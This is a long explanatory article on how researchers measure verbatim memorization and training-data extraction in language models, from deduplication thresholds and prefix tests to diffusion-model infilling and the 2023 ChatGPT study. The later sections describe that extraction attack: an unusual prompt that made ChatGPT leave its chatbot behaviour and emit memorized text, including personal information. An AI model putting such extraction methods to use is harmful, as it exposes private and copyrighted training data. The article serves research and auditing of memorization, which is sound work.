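|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, datasets and output | 50 tokens | about 200 | 50 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, default | 100 characters | 100 | about 25 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, C4 models | 400 characters | 400 | about 100 |
| text-dedup, default | 100 bytes | 100 | about 25 |

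The code also lets users set their own threshold, which makes larger mistakes possible. In a bug report, one user described running it on a text file from C4 with a threshold of 15. If the file was plain text, the code would have treated any repeated string of 15 characters, or about three English words, as a duplicate.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline that avoids the problem by converting the text with GPT-2's tokenizer before running the same code, so the minimum match length really is 50 tokens. The program then converts each match back into characters and deletes them from the original document.

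## The 2022 test that gives a model the start of a passage and checks the next 50 tokens

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues gave models the openings of passages from their training data and checked whether the models correctly produced the next 50 tokens. The 2021 deduplication study had counted copies in text that models generated without a prompt, which doesn't show how much more they would repeat after the right prompt. Researchers and model developers still use versions of the 2022 test.

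### The test and an example

The test cuts a training passage x into a prefix p and a suffix s, which is always the last 50 tokens:

x = p ‖ s

The model then continues p for 50 tokens under greedy decoding. If f(p) stands for this continuation, the passage counts as extractable only when f(p) = s, token for token. The extraction rate for N passages is the share that meet this condition:

rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(pᵢ) = sᵢ]

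Here 1[…] equals 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

One passage in the study comes from a page of quotations, and its prefix ends with "A new idea is first". The original continues "condemned as ridiculous, and then dismissed as trivial, until finally" and credits the saying to William James. A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced all 50 tokens. A model with 2.7 billion parameters matched the original through "trivial", then wrote a different ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. The smallest model kept repeating the phrase "a man of principle". The test counts these last two outputs equally as failures.

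The suffix is 50 tokens long, the same as the minimum match in the deduplication study, and four researchers worked on both studies. Carlini and colleagues say that 50 tokens is well over the length of a typical English sentence.

### Two samples from the Pile

Carlini and colleagues mainly tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from the Pile. Testing the largest model on the whole dataset would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they used samples of it.

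One was a random sample, which can show roughly how much of the Pile a model has memorized. The paper gives the sample's size as 50,000 passages in one place and 100,000 in another. A random sample contains very few heavily repeated passages, so the researchers also built a balanced sample of about 500,000. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, in steps of 50, they grouped passages by how often they occur in the Pile and took 1,000 from each group. One group held passages that occur six to eight times, and another held passages that occur 724 to 861 times. They counted the copies with the suffix array from the deduplication study.

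The balanced sample has far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole, so its percentages greatly overstate the share of the Pile that a model can reproduce. They are still useful for comparing models and prompts.

### Size, repetition and context

In the balanced sample, the extraction rate rose with model size, the number of copies and prefix length. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so multiplying any of them by a fixed factor added about the same number of percentage points to the rate each time.

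A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed, or about six points per doubling. Larger models memorized most of what smaller ones had, and more, but the largest model failed to complete 293 of the 4,812 passages that the smallest completed.

Models rarely completed passages that had only a few copies in the training data, and the completion rate rose steadily up to about 900 copies. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. The researchers also tested the models from the deduplication study. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on the original data completed 3.6%, and the model trained without repeated 50-token runs completed 1.2%. Deduplication did not lower the rate for passages with more than about 100 copies, perhaps because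 it had missed some copies.

Prefix length made a similarly large difference. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, a gain of about ten percentage points per doubling. The researchers also compared passages of different lengths with the same amount of context, to check whether long documents are easier to memorize. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that the extra context caused the increase.

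Rates in the random sample were much lower. With 950 tokens of context, the largest model completed 7% of passages and the smallest 4%.

### What GPT-2 completed without the training data

A larger model is also better at predicting text it has never seen, so a rising extraction rate doesn't prove that it has memorized more. To separate the two effects, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the balanced sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did barely better than smaller ones.

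If GPT-Neo could predict the same passages as GPT-2 without having memorized them, about six of its 40 percentage points would be false positives. The true number may be lower, since some of the passages could also have been in GPT-2's training data. Either way, most of GPT-Neo's score reflects memorization.

The control matters more for the random sample, where the largest version of GPT-2 completed 2% of passages, more than a quarter of the 7% for the largest GPT-Neo model. GPT-2 was also nearly twice as accurate with a 950-token prefix as with a 50-token one. A long prefix therefore helps a model predict text it has not memorized, so a 50-token match is slightly weaker evidence of memorization after a long prefix than after a short one.

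One of the study's examples shows how this can happen. The prefix announces a transport conference in Manchester, breaks off at "United Kingdo" and starts the announcement again. The correct suffix mostly repeats the prefix, including the missing letter. The smallest model reproduced the suffix. Carlini and colleagues say the model memorized the typo, but it could have copied the typo from the prompt. The next larger model wrote "Kingdon" but otherwise matched the suffix, and the test counted that as a failure.

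Researchers can remove some of these passages beforehand. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, tested models in 95 languages, with 50,000 passages for most of them, and filtered out repeated strings and long runs of meaningless digits. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) instead compares two probabilities for each suffix s:

score = P(s | p) / P(s)

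A high score means the suffix is much more probable after its own prefix than without it. Names of places and politicians tend to score low because a model often produces them anyway. Work from 2026 also checks matches against text a model could not have seen.

### The prefix matters as much as the suffix

The 33% and 65% results came from the same model and suffix length, but different prefix lengths. A study that reports "50-token extraction" without giving the prefix length therefore omits a detail that can nearly double its result. Many researchers now use 50 tokens for both the prefix and the suffix, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

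An attacker is more likely to have a short prefix than a long one, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce the risk of extraction by limiting the length of prompts. But an auditor who tests only short prefixes may miss memorized passages that the model reproduces only when given a longer prompt.

A longer prefix cannot make a model reproduce just any text. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues expect longer prefixes to reveal more memorization only where there is more to find. The effect also depends on the type of suffix. In the study of the prior-aware score, longer prefixes helped much less with four-token names than with 50-token suffixes.

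The text around the prefix can also change the result. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compares prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, with and without other text in front of them. The longer the prefix, the less the added text changed which passages the model exposed. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) finds that models copy most when the prefix is at the beginning of the input. When the prefix came later, the models needed a longer one and still copied less. With the prefix at the beginning, the two smaller models copied less as it grew longer.

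### Biderman and colleagues' 32-token version

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. They asked whether a developer could predict which passages a large model would memorize by testing a smaller or partly trained one. To answer this, they had to test individual passages across the whole training set, whereas Carlini and colleagues needed only averages from a sample.

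They chose the short lengths to save computing power. Running a model over all its training data takes about a third as much computing as training it, so testing seven stages of training, as they wanted to, would have taken more than the training itself. They therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence. Their reasons for using a 32-token suffix, about 128 characters of English, did not include how likely a match of that length is to be a coincidence.

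Biderman and colleagues also gave partial credit, using the share of positions where the generated token G equals the true token S:

score = (1/32) × Σ 1[S₃₂₊ᵢ = G₃₂₊ᵢ], for i = 1 to 32

Biderman and colleagues illustrate the score with invented ten-token continuations. The true text after "The patient name is" is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." If the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom.", seven of the ten tokens match and the score is 0.7, although the model got the name wrong. If the true text is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax", the score is only 0.3, because the extra word "really" shifts everything after it by one position. A partial score can therefore be higher for a wrong answer than for a nearly correct one. They counted a passage as memorized only if it scored 1.

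A study of Pythia, a family of models that all saw the same training text in the same order, found that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model did. But those shared passages were only 19.7% of everything the larger model memorized. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorized only 79.5% of the passages that the 12-billion-parameter model did. A developer who wants to keep a particular passage out of a large model therefore can't rely on a small one not having memorized it. Testing the largest model early didn't work well either. About a sixth of the way through training, it had memorized only half of the passages it had already seen and would reproduce at the end.

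Later work has reused both the length and the data. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* takes 20,000 memorized passages for each Pythia model it tests from the list Biderman and colleagues published. It uses prefixes and suffixes of 16, 32 and 50 tokens, and the 16-token length is meant to capture short memorized spans. Sixteen tokens is about 12 words of English, so a correct completion of that length is much weaker evidence of memorization than a longer one.

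### How developers report the test

Google publishes results from the 50-and-50 version for its own models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of openly available models, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers the company's main commercial models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. All three reports count a passage as exactly memorized if all 50 tokens match, and as approximately memorized if the continuation is within an edit distance of 10%.

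For Gemma 3, approximate matches outnumbered exact ones by about 24 to 1 on average, so an exact-match test alone would have missed about 96% of the memorized passages. The ratio was 1.5 to 1 for the first Gemma models and 14 to 1 for Gemini 1.5. Google also reports that total memorization fell from one generation of models to the next, but counting only exact matches would make the drop look much larger than it was.

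For VaultGemma, Google tested about a million passages and detected no memorization of either kind. If the passages were a fair sample, the true rate for this prefix length is probably below about three in a million. However, in the largest GPT-Neo model, a 50-token prefix revealed about half as much memorization as a 450-token prefix, so Google's rates for its other models probably understate what longer prompts would reveal.

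Google also checked the memorized outputs with a tool that detects personal information, and found none for Gemma 3 or the Gemini 2 models. The tool flags too much text as personal information, which makes a result of zero more convincing. But Google ran it only on outputs that matched a 50-token suffix exactly or approximately, so it would not have checked a correct phone number in an otherwise new sentence.

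Other developers have chosen different lengths. *Apertus* (2025), a report on openly developed multilingual models, uses prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and suffixes of 500. The developers put passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times and found no memorization at any prefix length. They credit a training method that excludes some tokens from what the model learns to predict, which breaks up long passages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which documents a collection of European Portuguese web text, cuts each document in half and counts how many words in a row the model gets right.

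| Report | Prefix | Continuation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, *Gemini 2.5*, *VaultGemma* | 50 tokens | 50 tokens | Exact match, or within 10% edit distance |
| *Apertus* | 50 to 5,000 tokens | 500 tokens | Share of the original in matching order, and longest unbroken match |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | First half of the document, up to 2,048 tokens | Second half | Matching words in a row |

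In the Portuguese test, more than 99% of samples had six or fewer matching words in a row. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because memorized passages are rare and any long copies would be in the remaining samples. A more useful result is that a model trained further on the Portuguese collection scored about the same as the model it was built from, which suggests that the extra training added little memorization.

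### One prompt and one exact answer

*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) objects that the test gives a model only one chance, while a real attacker can try many prompts and often several versions of a model. The paper therefore counts a passage as extracted if any combination of prompt and model produces it. It tests two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, on 100,000 training sequences, with a default prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each.

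Models reproduced some passages after a short prefix but not after a long one, so combining several prefix lengths extracted more than the longest prefix, 500 tokens, did alone. Combining results from different stages of training raised the extraction rate about 1.5 times. Varying two things at once, such as the prompt and the model size, extracted two to three times as much as the default test. For Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, the combined rate was about as high as the best single-attempt rate for models trained on the original data.

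The same approach also recovered more personal information. More and colleagues took 2,000 examples from the Pile and prompted the models with the text just before each one. The best single model produced the right answer within 100 tokens in 22% of cases, and combining training stages raised this to 33%. Only the name or number itself has to match, so this test can detect secrets far shorter than 50 tokens.

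More and colleagues also object to exact matching. With 500-token suffixes, accepting 95% similarity doubled the extraction rate. Carlini and colleagues had already found that the test can miss reproduced training data when two training passages share a prefix, because the model may continue with the wrong passage. Among passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% matched text somewhere in the Pile. They kept the narrower test because searching the whole dataset every time took too much computing power.

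A critic might reply that every passage would eventually count as extractable with enough prompts. More and colleagues answer that other researchers have tried and failed to optimize prompts for text a model has not memorized. This answer is good for unusual text but weaker for predictable text, where each extra attempt is another chance to match by luck. A rate that combines several prompts therefore needs the same kind of control that GPT-2 provided for the single-prompt test.

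The gain from extra attempts also depends on what changes between them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* keeps the prompt the same and samples ten continuations. For an openly trained model called Comma, 2.15% of single continuations reproduced the next 50 tokens, and 3.1% of prompts did so at least once in ten attempts. Prompts that worked at least once worked about seven times out of ten on average, so repeating them added little. Carlini and colleagues gained less than two percentage points on average from beam search, which keeps many partial continuations and looks for the most probable complete one. Later studies calculate the probability that sampling would produce the suffix.

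### Models that fill gaps

Some language models do not write from left to right. Google's T5 models, for example, learned by restoring tokens that their developers had removed from a text. Carlini and colleagues could not give T5 a prefix and ask for a suffix, so they removed a random 15% of a passage's tokens and counted the passage as memorized if the model restored them all. In a 200-token passage, the model receives 170 tokens and must restore the other 30.

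By this measure, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for GPT-Neo. The two figures come from different tasks and different training data, so they don't show that T5 memorized 15 times less. Coincidental matches also affected the T5 results. Passages with 138 to 158 copies had a higher rate than passages with 159 to 196, mainly because many in the first group were blank space, which is easy to restore.

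Diffusion language models make the issue more pressing. They start with a text full of gaps and fill them over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the prefix test to gaps in any position, but uses only prefixes when it compares these models with left-to-right ones. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that this underestimates the risk. They define extraction with a mask m that marks the hidden tokens. A passage x counts as extracted if the model restores it exactly from what remains:

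g(x ⊗ m) = x

Here x ⊗ m is the passage with the marked tokens hidden, and g is the process that fills them in. The ordinary prefix test is the special case where the mask covers everything after the prefix.

Wang and Asokan took 100-token passages and revealed 50 tokens of each. The table gives their results for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with about 8 billion parameters.

| Tokens revealed | Passages restored exactly | Hidden tokens restored |
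|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 5.14% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 5.28% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 8.28% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 8.08% |
| Random 50 | 0.37% | 56.22% |

With random gaps, the model restored most of the hidden tokens but rarely a whole passage. Wang and Asokan attribute the high token score largely to the visible words around each gap, which often leave only one plausible choice. They therefore treat exact restoration as the measure of risk. If the model had an independent 56% chance of restoring each token, it would restore all 50 about three times in ten trillion attempts. It actually did so 0.37% of the time, which means that its successes are concentrated in a few passages that it can restore almost completely.

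Prefix and random masks can both hide 50 tokens, but a model continuing a prefix must generate all 50 in a row, while a model filling random gaps can use the original text around nearly every one. Applying the same 50-token threshold to both tests therefore doesn't make their results comparable.

Wang and Asokan also hid only the email addresses in a collection of Enron emails. After training on those emails, LLaDA restored 40.5% of the addresses exactly, compared with 1.4% before the training. When they gave LLaDA only the text before each address, it restored 16.3%. A left-to-right model of similar size restored 35.9% from the same prompts.

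These results come from models that the researchers deliberately trained on the test data for five rounds, because the diffusion models' original training data is not public. The results show that the form of the test can change the outcome, but they don't measure how much these models memorized before their release.

Left-to-right models can also learn to fill gaps in text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares such a model with an ordinary one, using a 100-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. It counts the passages where each model gives the exact suffix a probability of at least 0.1%, and finds 2,230 for the gap-filling model and 3,279 for the ordinary one. The gap-filling model was trained on repeated passages that were cut up differently each time, so a test that always starts from a prefix may miss some of what it memorized.

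## The 2023 extraction from ChatGPT, checked against nine terabytes of text

The prefix-and-suffix test works only for someone who has the training data, which companies such as OpenAI keep secret. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues studied how much of that data an attacker without access to it could extract from a model. They tested nine models with public training data, nine without, and ChatGPT. A program checked all the output for matches of at least 50 tokens.

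### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Nasr and colleagues separated two kinds of memorization that earlier papers had often treated as one. A training passage is extractable if an attacker without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. It is discoverable if the model produces it when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data, as in the 2022 test. Neither definition includes a minimum length, so the researchers had to add one.

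Earlier attacks and prefix tests gave estimates of memorization that differed by a factor of about 100,000. The hand-checked 2020 attack recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, while prefix tests with about 50 tokens of context suggested that many models could reproduce roughly 1% of theirs. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the attack results as a loose lower bound on total memorization and the prefix results as a loose upper bound.

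The gap had two possible explanations. Real prefixes might extract far more training text than an attacker's guesses can, or attacks might already have been producing a lot of training text that nobody recognized because a person had to look up each candidate. To find out, Nasr and colleagues kept the old kind of attack, which prompts a model with a few words of web text, but used a program to look up the candidates.

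### The nine-terabyte reference corpus

When a model's training data are public, the program can search them directly. For the other models, the researchers built a reference corpus from the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, which are all public training collections. Dolma, at 5.6 terabytes, makes up more than half of the corpus, and RedPajama about a quarter.

Nine terabytes is the size of the text after the researchers converted it to tokens and removed duplicate documents. The Pile takes up 825 gigabytes as plain text but 400 in this list. If each token takes two bytes, as in the code from the 2021 deduplication study, the corpus holds about 4.5 trillion tokens. The researchers searched it with a suffix array, as in that study. Building the array and running all the searches took three weeks on one machine with 176 processor cores.

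The program counted a match if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical to text in the corpus. The researchers also required the matching string to have high entropy, which here means roughly that its contents are varied. This filter removes repeated blank space and lists of numbers.

Varied text can still be predictable. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, shows that the strings counted as memorized by ChatGPT included lists of letter pairs in alphabetical order, such as "pg ph pi pj". Every pair is different, but a capable model could continue the list from the pattern alone.

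### A second reason for 50 tokens

To choose the minimum length, Nasr and colleagues searched RedPajama for text that overlapped with news articles that were certainly written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this to 50 to be "extremely conservative".

Lee and colleagues had also doubled 25 tokens to 50 in 2021, but they based the 25 on reading matches between existing documents. The news articles are a more direct test of coincidence, because text written after a collection was complete cannot be the source of anything in it. The agreement on 25 tokens is reassuring, but three researchers worked on both studies and already knew the earlier figure. Neither study measured anything that required doubling it exactly.

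The researchers also do not report how many news articles they tested. Their description leaves unclear whether they compared the articles with RedPajama or with one another, and only a comparison with RedPajama would resemble the search they later ran on model output. Even if they used RedPajama, the full corpus is about four times as large, so chance matches are more likely in it. News articles also differ from code and legal boilerplate, where long matches are more common. Like the 2021 evidence, the articles do not show how often a language model would match existing text by chance. Cooper and colleagues addressed this problem in 2026 by testing models on text that was not in their training data.

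One of ChatGPT's outputs shows why short matches are unconvincing. It contains the phrase "I mean, it was dark, but", which is ten tokens long and also occurs in the corpus. The researchers think that occurrence is probably not why the model produced the phrase. The same output contains a novelist's biography that lists several series and their individual titles in order, which is much harder to explain as coincidence.

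In an appendix, the researchers call the 50-token definition "somewhat arbitrary". They got different totals with other lengths, but if one model had memorized more than another at 50 tokens, it also had at 40 and at 100. The threshold therefore matters more for estimating how much a model has memorized than for comparing models.

The 2025 version drops the news articles and justifies the 50-token minimum by "conventions from prior work", so readers have to go back to the 2021 or 2023 papers for the evidence.

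The amount of text in 50 tokens also still varied. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues put it at about 38 words or 250 characters, more characters than either earlier conversion gave. Yet in one of their experiments, the shortest string that met the 50-token rule had only 58 characters.

### A billion tokens from each model

Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from almost every model they tested. The table gives the share of those tokens that were part of a match, and the number of different 50-token strings among the matches. The training data for the models in the first five rows are public and form part of the reference corpus. For the other models, the search can miss copied text that is not in the corpus.

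| Model | Parameters (billions) | Output tokens in matches | Different 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 101,585 |
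| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 38,941 |

The two measures can rank models differently. Copied text made up nearly twice as large a share of RedPajama's output as of LLaMA's, but LLaMA produced a slightly larger number of distinct copied strings. As in the 2021 study, the share includes every repetition of a passage.

The number of different strings is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how much text the researchers generate. In the table, the smaller Pythia model produced more different strings than the larger GPT-Neo model. When the researchers generated much more text, Pythia increasingly repeated strings it had already produced, and GPT-Neo overtook it. With 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo produced more than 30 million different strings, about 50 times the number in the table.

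Removing duplicates from the training data made little difference. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated data had a slightly higher share of copied tokens, 0.596%, than the one trained on the original data, and about as many different copied strings. In 2021, deduplication had reduced copying about tenfold. Nasr and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the coarser method that Pythia's developers used.

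GPT-2 provides the clearest comparison with the older approach. The 2020 attack confirmed 604 memorized examples from about 154 million tokens of output, while the automated search found 165,628 different strings in a billion tokens. Unrecognized copying therefore explains much of the gap between the earlier estimates. The two counts use different units, so the 274-fold difference between them does not mean that GPT-2 had memorized 274 times as many passages.

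### Why 50-token strings are not passages

A copied passage usually contains many 50-token strings. One string starts at the first token, another at the second, and so on until fewer than 50 tokens remain. A passage of n tokens therefore contains this many strings of length k:

number of strings = n − k + 1

With k = 50, a 200-token passage contains 200 − 50 + 1 = 151 overlapping 50-token strings, each sharing 49 tokens with the next. Four separate 50-token passages, which also total 200 tokens, would add only four strings to the count. Long passages therefore add far more to the count than their length alone would suggest.

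GPT-2's 165,628 strings could come from about 1,100 different passages of 200 tokens each, or from about 15,000 passages of 60 tokens. The researchers do not report how long GPT-2's matches were, so readers cannot tell from the total how many passages it copied. They also cannot tell how many documents the passages came from, since one document can contain several passages and the same passage can appear in many documents.

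In a footnote to the conference version, Nasr and colleagues define "unique" more strictly. Under this definition, a memorized string is unique only if no other memorized string from the same model lies within an edit distance of 0.8, so two strings that differ by a shift of one token would count as one. But the totals are identical in both versions, and they are too high for this rule.

LLaMA's figures show why. Its matches covered 0.789% of a billion tokens, or 7.9 million tokens, and contained 2.9 million different strings. That is one new string for every 2.7 tokens, which is possible only if the count includes strings that overlap almost completely. Without overlap, 7.9 million tokens could hold at most about 158,000 50-token strings.

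Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 tokens lowers such a count in two ways. It removes an 80-token passage, which had contributed 31 strings. A 200-token passage still qualifies but contributes 101 strings instead of 151, even though the model has copied just as much of it.

### Comparing random prompts with real prefixes

Nasr and colleagues compared the two kinds of memorization using passages from the Pile that the 2022 prefix study had tested on the largest GPT-Neo model. They generated several hundred billion tokens from the same model with random prompts and checked which of the passages appeared in the output.

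| | Model completed the passage after its real prefix | Model did not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage appeared after random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Passage did not appear | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Of the 16,647 passages, 30.1% were discoverable and 14.5% were extractable. These percentages do not apply to the Pile as a whole, where the 2022 study found much lower rates. Passages with more copies in the Pile were again easier to obtain by either method.

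Random prompts recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable passages, or about 36%. So an attacker who knows nothing about the training data can obtain a substantial part of what an auditor can find, given enough output. Some of the remaining 3,211 passages might also appear if the researchers generated more text.

The 618 passages in the upper right show that the prefix test does not give an upper bound. The model produced these memorized passages after random prompts but failed to complete them when given their own prefixes. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding is responsible. A passage can fail the test if just one of its tokens is the model's second most likely, whereas sampling will sometimes pick that token and continue correctly.

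### More than 10,000 examples from ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorized very little. The researchers generated 50 million tokens with the attack they had used on the other models, and only 0.02% of those tokens were part of a match. The figure was 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that had not been trained to hold conversations.

The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made the chatbot stop behaving as a chatbot and produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. The prompt raised the rate of copying about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of tokens. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's summary for general readers, gives a rate above 5% for the most effective version. OpenAI has since blocked this attack.

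For about $200, Nasr and colleagues obtained more than 10,000 different memorized examples. The 2025 version of the paper reports 27,171 for the same cost. The longest example is over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred are over 1,000. The examples include paragraphs from novels, complete poems, the abstract of a scientific article, code and a bitcoin address.

These examples vary so much in length that they appear to be whole matching passages, whereas the 165,628 strings from GPT-2 were all exactly 50 tokens long. Comparing the two totals therefore doesn't show which model revealed more. Some examples also overlap, and four of the 100 longest contain the same lines about the film actor Harry Carey.

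With more money, the researchers could have extracted more text. Over 93% of the memorized strings appeared only once in ChatGPT's output, which suggests that they had seen only a small part of what the model could produce. A standard statistical method for estimating unseen items gave a lower bound of 1.5 million different 50-token strings. The researchers thought this was far too low, because the same method had needed vastly more data to give a reliable estimate for GPT-Neo. Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-Neo, they guessed that the true total was hundreds of millions of strings, or about a gigabyte of text.

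The one-gigabyte estimate makes sense only if the strings overlap. At four characters per token, 250 million non-overlapping 50-token strings would take up 50 gigabytes. If nearly every string adds only one new token to the previous one, the total is about one gigabyte.

The researchers used a different test for personal information. They labelled possible names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details in 15,000 outputs, then searched the corpus for each detail on its own, so the 50-token minimum did not apply. By this test, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal information. A match is convincing evidence of memorization for a phone number or an email address, but much weaker evidence for a common name, which would appear in nine terabytes of web text whether or not the model had memorized anything about that person.

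### What the corpus search missed

To find out how much the automated search missed, the researchers split 494 of ChatGPT's outputs into 50-token pieces and searched Google for each piece by hand. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, more than twice the 70 that the automated search had found in the corpus.

Missing web pages probably explain most of this difference, but the two checks also used different standards. The hand search counted text nearly identical to a web page, while the automated search required exact runs of 50 tokens. A changed word in the middle of an 80-token passage could leave two runs of about 40, both too short for the automated search to count.

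A larger corpus would not necessarily have solved the problem. The researchers estimated from smaller samples of the corpus that doubling its size would reveal only about 20% more memorized text. That estimate assumes that the added text would be of the same kind, but a collection's contents clearly matter as well as its size. The Pile, at 400 gigabytes, matched more of ChatGPT's output than RefinedWeb, which is more than twice as large. Google also covers many pages that none of the four collections includes.

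Some comparisons between models are uncertain because the corpus may contain more of one model's training data than another's. Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct matching strings as Falcon, a model of the same size. Better coverage of Mistral's training data could explain part of that difference, though Nasr and colleagues doubt that it could explain all of it.

### Why the prefix test failed on ChatGPT

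The researchers also used the examples from ChatGPT to test the prefix method on a model with secret training data. They took the 1,000 longest examples, which they knew the model had memorized, and gave ChatGPT everything except the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly and came within about five tokens of the right answer on another 4%.

OpenAI's non-conversational model completed 75% of the same examples exactly. This suggests that both models had memorized the text during their original training, and that ChatGPT's later training as a chatbot made it less likely to continue a passage on request. An auditor who relied on the prefix test would have concluded that ChatGPT had forgotten or never memorized almost all of these passages. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* therefore recommends that developers test the underlying model as well as the finished product.

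The 2025 study provides stronger evidence that the chatbot had memorized the text. Nasr and colleagues trained the model further so that it would continue documents instead of answering as an assistant. It then correctly produced the next 50 tokens for more than 75% of the memorized examples they had left out of that training.

The researchers also tested the retrained model on passages that might have been in OpenAI's training data, including excerpts from published books. It correctly continued about 4% of them for 50 tokens and 2.5% for 75 tokens. Requiring a 75-token match instead of the usual 50 would therefore have eliminated more than a third of the successes.

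## The 2024 study of ordinary prompts, which counted 50 characters

The attack on ChatGPT used a prompt that ordinary users would have no reason to write. Someone who asks for a cover letter or an explanation of chemotherapy expects new text, and may publish the answer without knowing that parts of it already exist elsewhere. Aerni and colleagues measured how often answers to ordinary prompts contain such text. They counted matches of at least 50 characters, which is a quarter to two-fifths of the length of 50 tokens.

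### Why the threshold changed

Aerni and colleagues give two reasons for the shorter length. The first is that ordinary prompts produce less copying than attacks do, so a threshold designed for attacks would leave little to measure.

The second reason for choosing 50 characters is that the researchers were interested in matches of moderate length. A chatbot has to know the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", and nobody minds if it repeats it, but people may object if it repeats a whole news article. Between these extremes are phrases and sentences that a model might repeat without anyone noticing. The researchers saw that strings of 50 characters include both rare memorized text and common idioms, and they considered this length a reasonable midpoint between memorization people want and memorization they don't.

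The 50-token rule came from doubling a length that coincidental matches did not seem to reach. Aerni and colleagues instead chose a length at which coincidental matches certainly occur, and used a comparison with human writers to show how common they are.

Counting characters also suits the study's comparison of language models with human writers. The models came from four developers whose tokenizers split text differently, and the human texts had no tokenizer. Fifty characters of English are the same amount of text for all of them.

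### The prompts and the models

The study uses 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks. The researchers wrote some of the prompts themselves, such as a request for a satire about self-checkouts. They took others from the Reddit forums r/WritingPrompts, where people post story ideas, and r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. The table lists the tasks in each group from least to most overlap with the web, as Aerni and colleagues ranked them.

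| Kind of writing | Tasks (number of prompts) | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | Short stories (1,000), satire (20), fictional letters (20), personal blog posts (20), travel blog posts (20) | 1,080 |
| Argumentative | Book reviews (750), film reviews (726), essays (20), recommendation letters (20), statements of purpose (20) | 1,536 |
| Expository | Simple explanations (1,000), news after the training cutoff (20), tutorials (20), news before the cutoff (20), encyclopedia articles (20) | 1,080 |

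The averages give every task equal weight, so 20 encyclopedia articles count as much as 1,000 short stories. The 11 small tasks contain 6% of the prompts but make up nearly three-quarters of the average. The researchers partly made up for this by generating five answers to each prompt in the small tasks and one in the large ones, but the average still depends on which tasks they chose.

The study tested 11 models from 2024: three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and two from Google. It sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. Repeating the experiments at a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, raised the overlap only marginally.

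To check that their prompts resembled real use, the researchers also examined 72,839 conversations between people and chatbots. Of these, 58,164 came from a public collection called WildChat and 14,675 from another called LMSYS-Chat-1M. They used only the first exchange of each conversation, and only English replies of at least 500 characters.

None of the developers had disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched a reference corpus of ten terabytes of web text, as Nasr and colleagues had done. The corpus ends in March 2022, but OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models were trained on text up to 2023 or 2024, so the search could not find anything copied from later pages.

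### How the overlap rate works

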